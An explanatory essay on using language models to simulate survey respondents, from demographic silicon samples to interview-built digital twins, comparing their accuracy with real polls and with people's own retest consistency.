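# Simulating individual people from interviews instead of asking them

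## What does it mean to simulate a person, and why do it instead of asking?

In survey research, to simulate a person is to have a computer program answer questions the way that person would. Suppose a retired nurse in Ohio gives a two-hour interview about her childhood, schooling, marriage, work on the wards, a brother's arrest and her opinion of the police. She then fills in a questionnaire, which includes a question about whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people. A researcher gives a language model the interview transcript and the same question, instructs it to answer as the nurse would, and checks whether its answer matches hers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

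A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The prompt is the text that the program receives and continues. In the nurse's case, the prompt contains the transcript, the survey item with its permitted answers, and the instruction to reply as this person. The transcript is the model's only information about her, so its answers come from the transcript and general patterns learned in training. If the researcher swaps in another transcript, the same model answers as somebody else. An interview-built agent is just this pairing of a language model with one real person's interview.

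A simulation of a person produces a prediction. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, call a simulated answer a model-based approximation of what a person might say and distinguish it from direct observation of a human being. How much this distinction matters depends on the purpose. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are forecasts or measurements. Recht, a computer scientist who doubts that simulated respondents are a good idea, sees nothing wrong with modeling when the aim is to forecast. A forecaster can predict an election without talking to voters, then check the prediction against the vote count. An attitude such as trust in strangers has no such count, so a researcher can check a simulated answer only by asking the person.

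### A population, a type or one person

Talk of "simulating people" runs together three tasks, and a program can do well at one of them while failing at another.

A researcher who simulates a population wants accurate totals. If 40 of every 100 adults say that most people can be trusted, 40 of every 100 simulated adults should say so, but it doesn't matter which ones. The usual tool is a silicon sample, a set of survey respondents that a language model simulates, mostly from demographic profiles. The political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. Rothschild and colleagues prefer "synthetic responses" because, in their view, nobody has sampled anything.

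To simulate a demographic type, the researcher gives the model a short list of traits: a woman, 67, white, two years of college, a Democrat. The model's answer is a guess about people who fit that description. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins, describes such simulations as capturing a group's tendencies at one moment, not how a specific individual behaves over time. Two women who share every trait on the list get the same prompt, so any difference between their simulated answers is chance. If 70 in 100 women of this description distrust strangers, even the best model can do no better than guess that all of them do, which is wrong for 30.

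Simulating an individual means predicting that person's own answers, including those that differ from the answers of others of the same sex, age, education and party. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that engineers used this term for models of machines long before language models existed. Researchers can build a digital twin from an interview, from a person's answers to earlier surveys, or from other records such as old messages.

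A simulation can reproduce a population's answers while matching individuals poorly, or match individuals better while misrepresenting the population. Suppose 40 of 100 people trust others and 60 do not. A program that randomly assigns 40 trusting answers and 60 distrustful ones reproduces the population perfectly, but on average it matches only 52 individuals (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52). A program that answers "can't be too careful" for everybody matches 60, but its simulated population contains no trusting people. Park and colleagues insist that a good score on individuals does not guarantee a good picture of the population. A good picture of the population can also miss every person in it who is at all unusual. A claim that simulated people are "accurate" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it specifies the level tested, such as individuals or the population, and *Psychometric Comparability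 of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to report this.

### What a fair comparison requires

If the prompt already contains the nurse's answer to the trust item, a match shows only that the model can copy. Researchers therefore test the simulation on held-out questions, which the real person has answered but whose answers are not given to the simulation. When the prompt includes the person's other survey answers, researchers first remove the item the model is to predict and any close paraphrases of it, because the model could copy the answer from those too.

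Many of the questions, including the one on trust, come from the General Social Survey. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has conducted the survey with nationally representative samples of American adults since 1972, almost every year until 1994 and every second year since. It covers topics as different as religion, government spending and sexuality.

The nurse may also answer differently if a researcher asks her the trust item again two weeks later, because she misread it the first time, never had a settled view, or has changed her mind. Test-retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when asked again. In research on interview-built agents, the interval is usually two weeks, which Park and colleagues consider short enough that few attitudes should really have changed. Researchers can use this figure to judge a simulation's accuracy. If a person repeats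 only 75 of 100 answers, a simulation that matches 70 of the original answers is rather good, though it would look mediocre against a standard of 100.

A program can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so test-retest agreement isn't strictly a ceiling on accuracy. If someone picks "can't be too careful" on seven days out of ten, her answers on two randomly chosen days will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A program that always gave her more frequent answer would be right 70 percent of the time.

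Prompting, the approach described so far, leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples, which here are other participants' real answers. From several hundred other interviews and questionnaires, a fine-tuned model could learn how people who talk like the nurse tend to answer the trust item. But somebody must first have asked several hundred people that question, and people often want a simulation for new questions, which have no answers to train on.

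### Why not simply ask?

A researcher could phone the nurse and ask her, so simulating her is worthwhile only if it provides something that asking can't provide cheaply or at all.

One likely reason to simulate people instead of asking them is to save money. Survey researchers face falling response rates and rising costs, according to The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. The effort behind a good sample is easy to underestimate. In June 2026, Pew Research Center approached 4,069 members of its standing panel and 3,488 responded, a rate of 86 percent. But the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who ignored the original invitation or have since left the panel, was 3 percent, according to Pew's *Methodology* (2026).

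Simulation may save less money than it seems to, though. Rothschild and colleagues point out that online panels remain fairly cheap, and they suspect that the groups that cost the most to reach are also the ones models imitate worst. Building agents from interviews is also expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, which comes to about $63,000 for 1,052 people before any other expenses. At that price, an agent makes sense only if researchers plan to ask it many questions.

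The speed of simulation appeals most to people who have to decide soon. The New Statesman (2026) reported in May that political campaigns were already using simulated respondents. A company called Prime Radiant was working on tools for a British mayoral election that would suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street. Its founders could update the underlying model every day, which is more often than an ordinary survey can be repeated.

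Simulation also permits repeated questioning. People get tired, and they remember earlier questions and their answers. A researcher can show the simulated nurse twenty versions of a health message, resetting the simulation each time, and pick the two or three most worth testing with real patients. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) lists public health messages, product launches and economic or political shocks as possible subjects for this sort of "what if" question.

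Some questions are also hard to put to the public. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions technical topics that would require training, and policy choices that depend on information companies and governments keep private. The paper proposes agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf in a discussion. This differs from predicting a survey answer because an advocate may bargain and compromise, but it raises the same worry about whether the agent represents the person accurately.

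### Questions about how AI models should behave

Developers of AI systems have a further reason to want substitutes. Alignment means making a system's behavior match intended goals and values, and somebody has to say what those values recommend in awkward cases. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Participants ranked four candidate responses to each prompt and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared the rankings with what the Model Spec implied. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

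AI systems do a growing share of alignment research, which increases the demand for human judgments. In the same project, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between the participants and the Model Spec, drafted changes to the rules, and tested whether the changes would bring the two closer. Researchers also drafted changes by hand, but OpenAI expects this to work badly as the number of participants grows. Safety policy is moving in the same direction. Anthis and colleagues describe specialists who write much of it with one another and with AI agents, in relative isolation from the public. An automated researcher that can draft and test rules around the clock will use up human judgments far faster than a panel of volunteers can supply them. Simulated judges would remove this limit if their judgments were good enough to use.

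A model-behavior question asks what an AI model should do in a given case. An invented example, the tenant question, runs as follows:

> A property company uses an AI model to answer tenants' messages. The model can read the company's files, which include an inspection report that found mold in one building. Repairs will begin in six weeks. The company has told the model not to discuss inspection reports. A tenant in that building, whose child has asthma, asks whether the apartment is safe. What should the model do?
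>
> - **Comply:** give general advice about asthma and leave the report out.
> - **Refuse:** say that it cannot answer questions about the building's safety.
> - **Warn:** suggest that the tenant have the apartment checked for mold, without mentioning the report.
> - **Disclose:** tell the tenant what the report found.

No fact settles the matter. OpenAI observes in a post about a dataset called CoVal that people judging responses in cases like this one usually trade one value against another, such as caution against helpfulness, rather than just checking whether an answer is correct. The tenant has an interest in knowing, the company has some claim to keep its files confidential, and people may disagree about whether a machine should ever overrule the business that deployed it. A developer might want to know what share of the public favors each option, what renters tend to say, or what the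 nurse in Ohio would say, and each of these calls for a different simulation. Her interview may well touch on landlords and sick children, but it is much less likely to mention what an AI model owes to a stranger. She could answer by picking one option or by ranking all four, as OpenAI's participants did. With a ranking, there are 24 possible answers to predict instead of four.

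## How well do simulations from demographic profiles reproduce public opinion?

Researchers were testing demographic simulations, which need only a few facts about each respondent, before anyone built agents from interviews. This work began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), Argyle and her colleagues proposed that GPT-3 could stand in for particular groups of Americans.

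Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had absorbed many biases from the many kinds of people who wrote its training text, rather than the one fixed bias that critics usually described. They also argued that a suitable description of a group in the prompt would bring out that group's biases. They called this property algorithmic fidelity: the model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and circumstances within a real group. They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Readers should also be able to work out from an answer what sort of person the prompt described. The answer should follow naturally from that description in content and tone. Attitudes, traits and behavior should be related to one another in the simulated data as they are in human data.

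To build a silicon sample, the researchers took the records of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and rewrote each record as a short backstory in the first person. For the nurse in Ohio it might run: "I am white. I am a woman. I am 67 years old. I am a Democrat. I live in Ohio." GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how this person had voted, and the researchers recorded the probability that it gave to each candidate. The backstories also correct for the fact that the authors of GPT-3's training text were not a cross-section of the country. The share of the population giving an answer is

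P(answer) = Σ P(answer | backstory) × P(backstory),

where the sum runs over all backstories. The mix of people, P(backstory), comes from the real survey, and the model supplies only the link between a person's traits and the answer.

The results were good by the standards of 2022. GPT-3 put the Republican share of the vote at 39.1 percent in 2012, against 40.4 percent among the ANES participants, and at 43.2 percent in 2016, against 47.7. Its largest miss was for 2020, an election held after its training text ended, when it gave 47.2 percent against 41.2. In another test, people read lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans and guessed whether a human had written them. They guessed "human" for 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. In a third test, pairs of survey answers were about as strongly associated in the simulated data as in the human data. Argyle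 and colleagues concluded that, in US politics, researchers could use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for a study with people.

That is a fairly modest use, and the vote test was fairly easy because the backstories included party and ideology, and most Democrats vote for the Democratic candidate. Few other survey answers are so easy to predict from the information in a backstory.

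### Good averages, poor data

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo a harder task. It had to adopt the demographic and political traits of ANES participants and rate eleven social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings came close to the real averages, so a researcher who checked only the averages would have approved the method.

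Behind the averages, the simulated ratings were much less spread out than the real ones, a fault known as variance compression. This hides disagreement and makes researchers too confident in their results. For a given number of respondents, the usual margin of error for an average is proportional to the spread of the answers, so if the simulated spread is half the true one, the margin will be half as wide as it should be. Bisbee and colleagues then estimated how traits such as age and party relate to the ratings, which is what most users of the ANES want to know. Of these estimates, 48 percent differed significantly from those in the real data, and in roughly a third of those cases the relationship was in the wrong direction.

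They also found that small changes in the prompt's wording changed the distribution of answers, and that an identical prompt gave different results three months later. A company can change the model behind a product's name without telling anyone, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the work.

These faults persist in models newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) tested 18 models against the Cooperative Election Study, another large academic survey of American voters. When they gave a model the same facts about each respondent in the same words but changed the order of the facts, the estimate for the whole population could move by ten points or more. That shift is entirely an artifact, and it is larger than many of the changes in opinion that pollsters try to detect. Kennedy and colleagues call the models' performance impressive compared with other sources of synthetic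 data, given how easy the models are to use, but they don't think it comes near to disrupting opinion research.

Instability of this kind can be reduced. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues fielded the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, both to people recruited through the online platform Prolific and to simulated respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covered 123 survey variables and 11,648 observations in 3 human and 21 synthetic datasets. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a summary on the blog of the German research network CRC TRR 190, describes three ways in which they generated the respondents:

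| How the researchers generated respondents | Consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| One prompt that requests a whole batch | 0.59 |
| One respondent after another | 0.75 |
| A diverse set of personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| Real people, for comparison | 0.87 |

The figures are the average rates at which results passed a consistency test when the survey was repeated. By this standard the third method is as reliable as a human sample. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better methods raised it far less than they raised consistency. A company that got the same answer from two runs of such a simulation would therefore learn that the procedure is repeatable, but very little about its customers. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, while perceptions of the products and relationships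 between variables were less so.

### What the polling organizations found

The most prominent recent test is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), which asked whether AI-generated data could duplicate the results of high-quality polls and answered "Not Really." Pew built digital twins from the profile data of members of its survey panel. The twins were not based on interviews, so they count as demographic simulations even though each one represented a specific person. They estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

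Pew has a position in this argument, which is that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, had already warned in May that AI polling can stereotype groups, struggle with Republican views and understate disagreement, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), a regional news report. Still, Pew is well placed to run the test because it has both the profiles and the real answers of the same people.

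Pew also examined "timely and topical" questions, which are worth treating separately because a language model's training data contains a lot about presidential approval and very little about a controversy from last week. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, from the polling firm Verasight, a simulation called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. This limits how much money the simulation could save, since it did well on questions that many real polls already cover.

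Verasight also tried newer models, combinations of models and a feed of live news. None of these helped, and some made the answers worse. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 changed the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had come from chance, ten times as many respondents would have divided it by the square root of ten, to about 2.2 points. The error is therefore a bias that the simulated respondents share.

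Pew's researchers also studied how simulated respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. Many people in real surveys have no opinion or don't know the fact in question, and pollsters often want to know how many. To simulate them, a language model has to imitate ignorance of things that its training text covers thoroughly. Verasight found that its simulated respondents almost never answered "don't know."

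Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an even more direct interest in these results than Pew does. Election results offer a check that neither firm controls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares predictions with the results of 14 Senate races in November 2026. In predicting the margin between the two main parties, the synthetic data had a root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the averages of real polls from the same day. The polls were more accurate but still not very good, and 14 races is a small sample. A simulation whose error is within two points of the polls' error may be quite useful in a race that nobody has polled.

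### Why groups come out wrong

Kennedy of Pew warned that simulations understate disagreement, while Pew's later study found that they exaggerate differences between groups. Both can be true if simulations understate disagreement within groups.

A simulation can match overall public opinion while exaggerating the differences between groups. For example, if 30 percent of one group and 50 percent of another group of equal size say that most people can be trusted, the overall figure is 40 percent. A simulation that reports 10 percent and 70 percent produces the same overall figure, but it widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 60 and shows the first group as nearly unanimous.

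The same thing can be put in terms of variance, the standard measure of spread. Count a trusting answer as 1 and a distrustful one as 0. Within a group where a share *p* is trusting, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the whole population is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages:

- real answers: 0.23 within + 0.01 between = 0.24
- simulated answers: 0.15 within + 0.09 between = 0.24

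The two totals are identical, so someone who checked only the national figure or the overall spread would not notice a problem with the simulation, even though it is badly wrong about what the first group thinks.

In this example, the researcher would do better to ignore the groups and guess 40 percent for both, which is wrong by 10 points each time, while the simulation is wrong by 20. This is typical of current models. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology and values. When prompted to answer as specific groups, the models were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

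Ratto's comparison is severe, since the survey average comes from asking people, and a researcher with no survey doesn't have it. But it rules out the common suggestion that silicon samples could fill in the small groups that a real survey reaches too rarely. Kennedy, Shor and Austin examined this suggestion directly and found that performance is substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The traits that define such a group are associated with different sets of opinions, and a model that relies on stereotypes has no good way to combine them.

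An analyst cannot tell from simulated answers alone whether to shrink or widen the differences between groups. Ratto found that the models compress differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others, and that they rarely reproduce which groups differ most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, they erased differences that the surveys show. Two models could also misrepresent the same group differently on the same question. THESEUS, the system that Verasight tested, pulled every party group toward an even split, the opposite of what Pew observed. Its estimates were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but by only 6.6 for the public as a whole, presumably because errors in opposite directions partly canceled.

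### Starting from a real result

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) avoids some of this by giving the model the real national result for a question and having it predict only how a particular group differs from that result. If the model predicts no difference, its answer is the national figure. Imam fine-tuned a language model for this task on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. The training data included no interviews or records of individuals.

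Imam measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match the published result. On 278 questions that the model had not seen, the results were as follows:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Use the national figure for every group | 5.6% |
| Add the group's last published gap from the national figure | 5.5% |
| Add the group's typical gap on earlier questions | 5.1% |
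| Fine-tuned language model | 4.5% |

So the model is more accurate than the baseline that outperformed the models in Ratto's test. On opinion surveys of the kinds seen in training, it also correctly predicted whether a group would fall above or below the national figure 84 percent of the time, against 77 percent for a simple statistical model. This is evidence that language models contain usable knowledge about how groups differ. The gain is small in absolute terms, though, because most groups answer much as their country does. The national figure, which itself has to come from a survey, is already within six points of a group's figure on average.

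Imam's simulation of passengers' responses to a planned metro closure, which used no survey, shows how much the model depends on the starting figure it is given. A conventional transport-planning formula predicted that 9.3 percent of affected riders would change their behavior. With this estimate to adjust, the model predicted 11.8 percent. Without it, the model predicted 45 percent, and its answers barely changed with the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows which number is right, but Imam treats the unaided prediction as a failure.

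The specialized model did worse than an alternative in two other comparisons in the paper, which limits what one should conclude from it. On questions whose wording was not in the training data, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, general-purpose models given the same national figures, were more accurate. On surveys conducted after the release of the underlying model, most of which repeated familiar questions, the specialized model did worse than simply carrying forward each group's last gap. Imam, who founded the company that sells the system, does not disclose the training sources, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results exactly.

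### Predicting experiments

The best evidence for demographic simulation comes from experiments. In a typical survey experiment, a researcher randomly divides people into groups, shows one group a message and another group nothing, and asks everyone the same question. The effect of the message is the difference between the groups' average answers.

Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, and colleagues collected 70 such experiments from the United States, with almost 120,000 participants, and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the researchers gave GPT-4, by now an old model, descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the messages and questions, and asked it to estimate how those people would respond under each condition. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real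 ones. In a 2024 draft of the study, the correlation was 0.85, and it was no lower for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so the model was not just recalling results it had read.

Bickley also warns that a system can predict human responses without understanding human behavior, and that silicon samples are not a direct substitute for people. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), earlier studies found that language models reproduce many experimental effects, at least in direction, but overestimate their size and often fail to reproduce opinions.

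It may seem odd that a method could predict how a message changes opinion without knowing what the opinion is. An invented example shows how it happens. A health agency tests two messages about a vaccine:

| | Real people who would take it | Simulated people who would take it |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 40% | 60% |
| Message A | 43% | 66% |
| Message B | 46% | 72% |

Every simulated figure is wrong by at least 20 points, so the simulation is useless as a poll. But it correctly shows that both messages work and that B works twice as well as A, which is all the agency needs to choose between them.

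Two kinds of error don't lower the correlation between predicted and real effects. Suppose the simulated average for any condition equals *a* + *k* × (the real average). The constant *a* is a general slant, for example toward answers that sound responsible. It is present with and without the message, so subtracting one average from the other removes it and leaves *k* times the real effect. In the table, *k* is 2, so the model doubles every effect. The correlation doesn't reflect this error either, because it measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, regardless of scale. Predictions that were all exactly double the real effects would have a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore compatible with poor estimates of how many people a message would persuade.

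The errors cancel because people are randomly assigned to receive the message or not. The two groups are alike on average, so a model that misjudges Republicans misjudges them equally in both conditions. When Republicans are compared with Democrats, the model's slant may differ between the parties, and subtracting one average from the other leaves that difference in the result. This is why skill at predicting experiments doesn't carry over to predicting group differences.

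An average effect doesn't show how answers are distributed. On a thermometer question, a group in which half the people answer 10 and half answer 90 has the same average as a group in which everybody answers 50. A message that raises every rating by five degrees has the same average effect on both groups. A model could therefore predict that effect exactly while representing a divided public as uniformly lukewarm. Variance compression, which Bisbee and colleagues found in ratings with accurate averages, is a milder case of the same error.

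For questions about model behavior, a developer might want to know about an effect, such as whether mentioning the child's asthma in the tenant question makes people more favorable to disclosing the inspection report. A demographic simulation has a fair chance of getting the direction of that effect right. But a developer writing a rule will more often want to know about levels and group differences, such as what share of people favor disclosure and how far renters differ from landlords, and few people have ever been polled on such questions.

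## How closely do the agents match the people they represent?

The best-known figure about interview-built agents is 85 percent. It comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of the study of 1,052 Americans, and it is easy to misread as 85 right answers out of 100. The agents matched 68.85 percent of the participants' answers to the General Social Survey. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched 81.25 percent of their own earlier answers. Normalized accuracy divides the agent's score by the person's:

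68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Dividing by the rate at which people repeat their own answers accounts for their inconsistency. But the ratio can make weak methods look better than they are, because even they score far above zero. On many survey questions, most people give the same answer, so a program with no information about the nurse can do well by always predicting the most common one. This method, called the modal-answer baseline, is right 59.3 percent of the time in the current data. Participants repeat 79.5 percent of their answers, so the baseline's normalized accuracy is 75 percent.

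### The 2026 figures

Park and colleagues substantially rewrote the study in 2026. They rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, which they used in the first version. They also dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because the interview includes nearly the same questions, such as whether the person is married. The main text now reports raw accuracy alongside the participants' own consistency, and the normalized figures have moved to the supplement.

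| Method | Answers matched | As a share of retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 44% | below 0 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers only | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview only | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Combined simulation (interview and survey answers together) | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
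| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column measures progress from the modal-answer baseline to the participants' own consistency, a distance of 79.5 − 59.3 = 20.2 points:

- demographic simulation: (60.4 − 59.3) ÷ 20.2 ≈ 5%
- interview only: (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ 20.2 = 50%
- combined simulation: (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ 20.2 ≈ 67%

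Of the 150 remaining questions, the average participant repeats her answer to about 119. Guessing the most common answer gets 89 of the 150 right, a demographic simulation gets 91, an agent built from an interview gets 104, and a combined simulation gets 109.

The gap is a better guide than the ratio to whether an agent represents a particular person, since a method that treats everyone alike should get no credit for doing so. Measured by the gap, demographic facts account for about two questions in 150, and nearly all the knowledge of the individual comes from the interview and the survey answers. The ratio gives demographics much more weight, with a few facts taking a simulation three-quarters of the way to the real person and the interview adding a useful refinement.

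Measuring results against this gap also has weaknesses. The baseline depends on the most common answer to each question, which nobody knows for a new question until people have been asked it. A demographic simulation reaches the same accuracy without that information. The two methods also make different errors. The baseline predicts the same answers for the nurse and her neighbor, while a demographic simulation distinguishes Democrats from Republicans to some extent but offsets that gain with errors elsewhere. And because the gap is only 20 points wide, each point of accuracy shifts the result by five percentage points, so small changes in the set of questions matter.

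Both scales depend on the participants' consistency in the retest, which may be rather high. On 108 of 131 comparable questions, their consistency over two weeks exceeded other researchers' reliability estimates from repeated waves of the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues suspect that some people remembered their first answers, or that filling in the form online made them more consistent. If so, the agents are slightly better than they look. But selection makes the agents look better, because the 1,052 participants are those who came back for the second round. For 415 people who gave an interview but did not complete that round, the combined simulation matched only 68.3 percent of answers. Its lead over demographic simulation was about the same for them, at 11.8 points compared with 12.4 for those who returned.

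The published normalized accuracies differ slightly from the ratios in the table because the researchers compute a ratio for each participant and then average the ratios, instead of dividing one average by another. For interview-built agents, the supplement gives 0.88, while 69.4 ÷ 79.5 is 0.87. Suppose two agents each match 70 percent of their person's answers, and one person repeats 90 percent of her own answers while the other repeats 60 percent. The ratio of the averages is 70 ÷ 75 = 0.93. The individual ratios are 0.78 and 1.17, and their average is 0.97. Inconsistent people raise the average, very slightly for the General Social Survey but by a lot for the personality results below.

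### What the newer model changed

Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of every kind of simulation by about four points. With GPT-4o, agents built from interviews matched 65.6 percent of answers to the 150 questions, and demographic simulations matched 56.2 percent. Those demographic simulations, run in 2024, had a normalized accuracy of 0.71 and did worse than a program that gives everybody the most common answer. With GPT-4o, the interview agents closed 31 percent of the gap, compared with 50 percent with Opus 5.5. The benefit of adding an interview hardly changed, going from 9.4 points to 9.0.

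*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on building digital twins from survey data, still cites the older GPT-4o normalized accuracies of 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews plus surveys and 0.74 for demographics. The current figures, with Opus 5.5, are 0.88, 0.92 and 0.77. Park and colleagues have also lowered the GPT-4o figure for demographics to 0.71, probably because they found that earlier versions had reported a run with a different set of background facts.

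Other projects use the same kind of ratio. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) cites results for Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. Digital twins built from it are 71.7 percent accurate, which is about 87.7 percent of the retest figure. That is close to the interview agents' 87 percent, but the tasks are different, and the ratio doesn't show how much of the score could be matched by guessing the most common answer. According to the paper, such benchmarks also don't show how much questioning of real people a researcher could avoid.

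In the 2026 study's strongest comparison, Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical classifier to predict a participant's answer to each question from their other survey answers and demographics. Trained on about 840 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, the classifier reached 72.6 percent, practically the same as the combined simulation, which used none of those answers. With 200 such answers, it reached 69.8 percent, about the same as an interview-built agent. A two-hour interview was therefore about as useful for prediction as 200 other people's answers to the same question.

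Fine-tuning gives even higher accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, on other participants' interviews and answers, which raised its accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. The same training with only demographic facts in the prompt produced 62.2 percent, so the higher accuracy depends on detailed information about the individual as well as on the training. Fine-tuning also requires real answers to the target questions.

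### Interviews, surveys and the kind of question

The 2024 version concluded that interviews inform a model better than surveys do. The 2026 table shows a tie, largely because of a difference in which survey answers the researchers withhold from the model. They now withhold only the answer being predicted, so a model predicting whether a person thinks sex before marriage is wrong still has that person's answer to the same question about 14- to 16-year-olds. In a test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, removing the whole block of related questions cut the survey simulation's accuracy from 64.3 to 60.2 percent, while interview-built agents scored 64.0. A survey is about as good as an interview for predicting answers to questions like those it contains. For topics the survey doesn't cover, the interview looks like the better source, although one test on 100 people is weak evidence.

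Accuracy also varies by type of question. The figures in parentheses are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 for a program that gives everyone the same answer and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Type of question | Demographic | Interview | Combined | Participants, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 62% (0.16) | 67% (0.28) | 71% (0.41) | 78% (0.56) |
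| Social and moral attitudes | 61% (0.16) | 65% (0.27) | 69% (0.40) | 79% (0.62) |
| Self-descriptions, such as health or class | 45% (0.10) | 66% (0.45) | 68% (0.49) | 76% (0.63) |
| Facts and behavior | 65% (0.08) | 80% (0.46) | 81% (0.49) | 85% (0.63) |

An interview adds 15 points to a demographic simulation's accuracy on facts and 21 on self-descriptions, but only 4 or 5 on attitudes. This is unsurprising, since people telling their life story mention their jobs and illnesses more often than their views on the death penalty. The overall score of 69.4 percent therefore overstates how well an interview predicts opinions. The tenant question requires a value judgment, so the closest row in the table is social and moral attitudes. There, interview-built agents achieve less than half of the participants' own agreement beyond chance.

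### Personality

Participants also filled in the Big Five Inventory, a 44-statement questionnaire that scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism from 1 to 5. Predicting the sample's average for everyone is off by 0.65 points per trait. Agents built from demographics are off by the same amount, those built from interviews by 0.57, those built from surveys by 0.49, and those built from both interviews and surveys by 0.47. The participants' own scores changed by 0.30 over two weeks. Interviews therefore close about a quarter of the gap between the error from predicting the average and the participants' own two-week change, and interviews plus surveys close about half.

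Park and colleagues calculate correlations within each person, by checking whether the five predicted scores rise and fall across the traits as the five real scores do. These results look much better, at 0.73 for demographic simulation, 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for the combined simulation and 0.95 for the retest. But if most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, an agent that predicts this pattern for everyone will correlate well with nearly everyone. Between-person correlation is a stricter test, which measures whether people with higher predicted scores on a given trait actually score higher on it. It averages 0.56 for interview-built agents, compared with 0.86 for the participants' retest.

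Normalizing makes the problem worse here. The agents predict people's personalities less accurately than people reproduce them, with an error of 0.47 against 0.30, but the average of the individual ratios is 1.00, which would imply that they do equally well. Dividing the combined simulation's correlation by the participants' gives a lower figure, 0.86 ÷ 0.95 = 0.91. The average is higher because a correlation over five numbers is unstable, and anyone whose own two sets of scores correlate weakly contributes a very large ratio.

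### Economic games

The study measures behavior through five decisions in economic games played for real money. In the dictator game, a player splits $5 with a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends part of $3 to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to send back; participants made both decisions. In the public goods game, four players each put some of their $4 into a pot that doubles and is then shared equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns $2 and the other earns $8.

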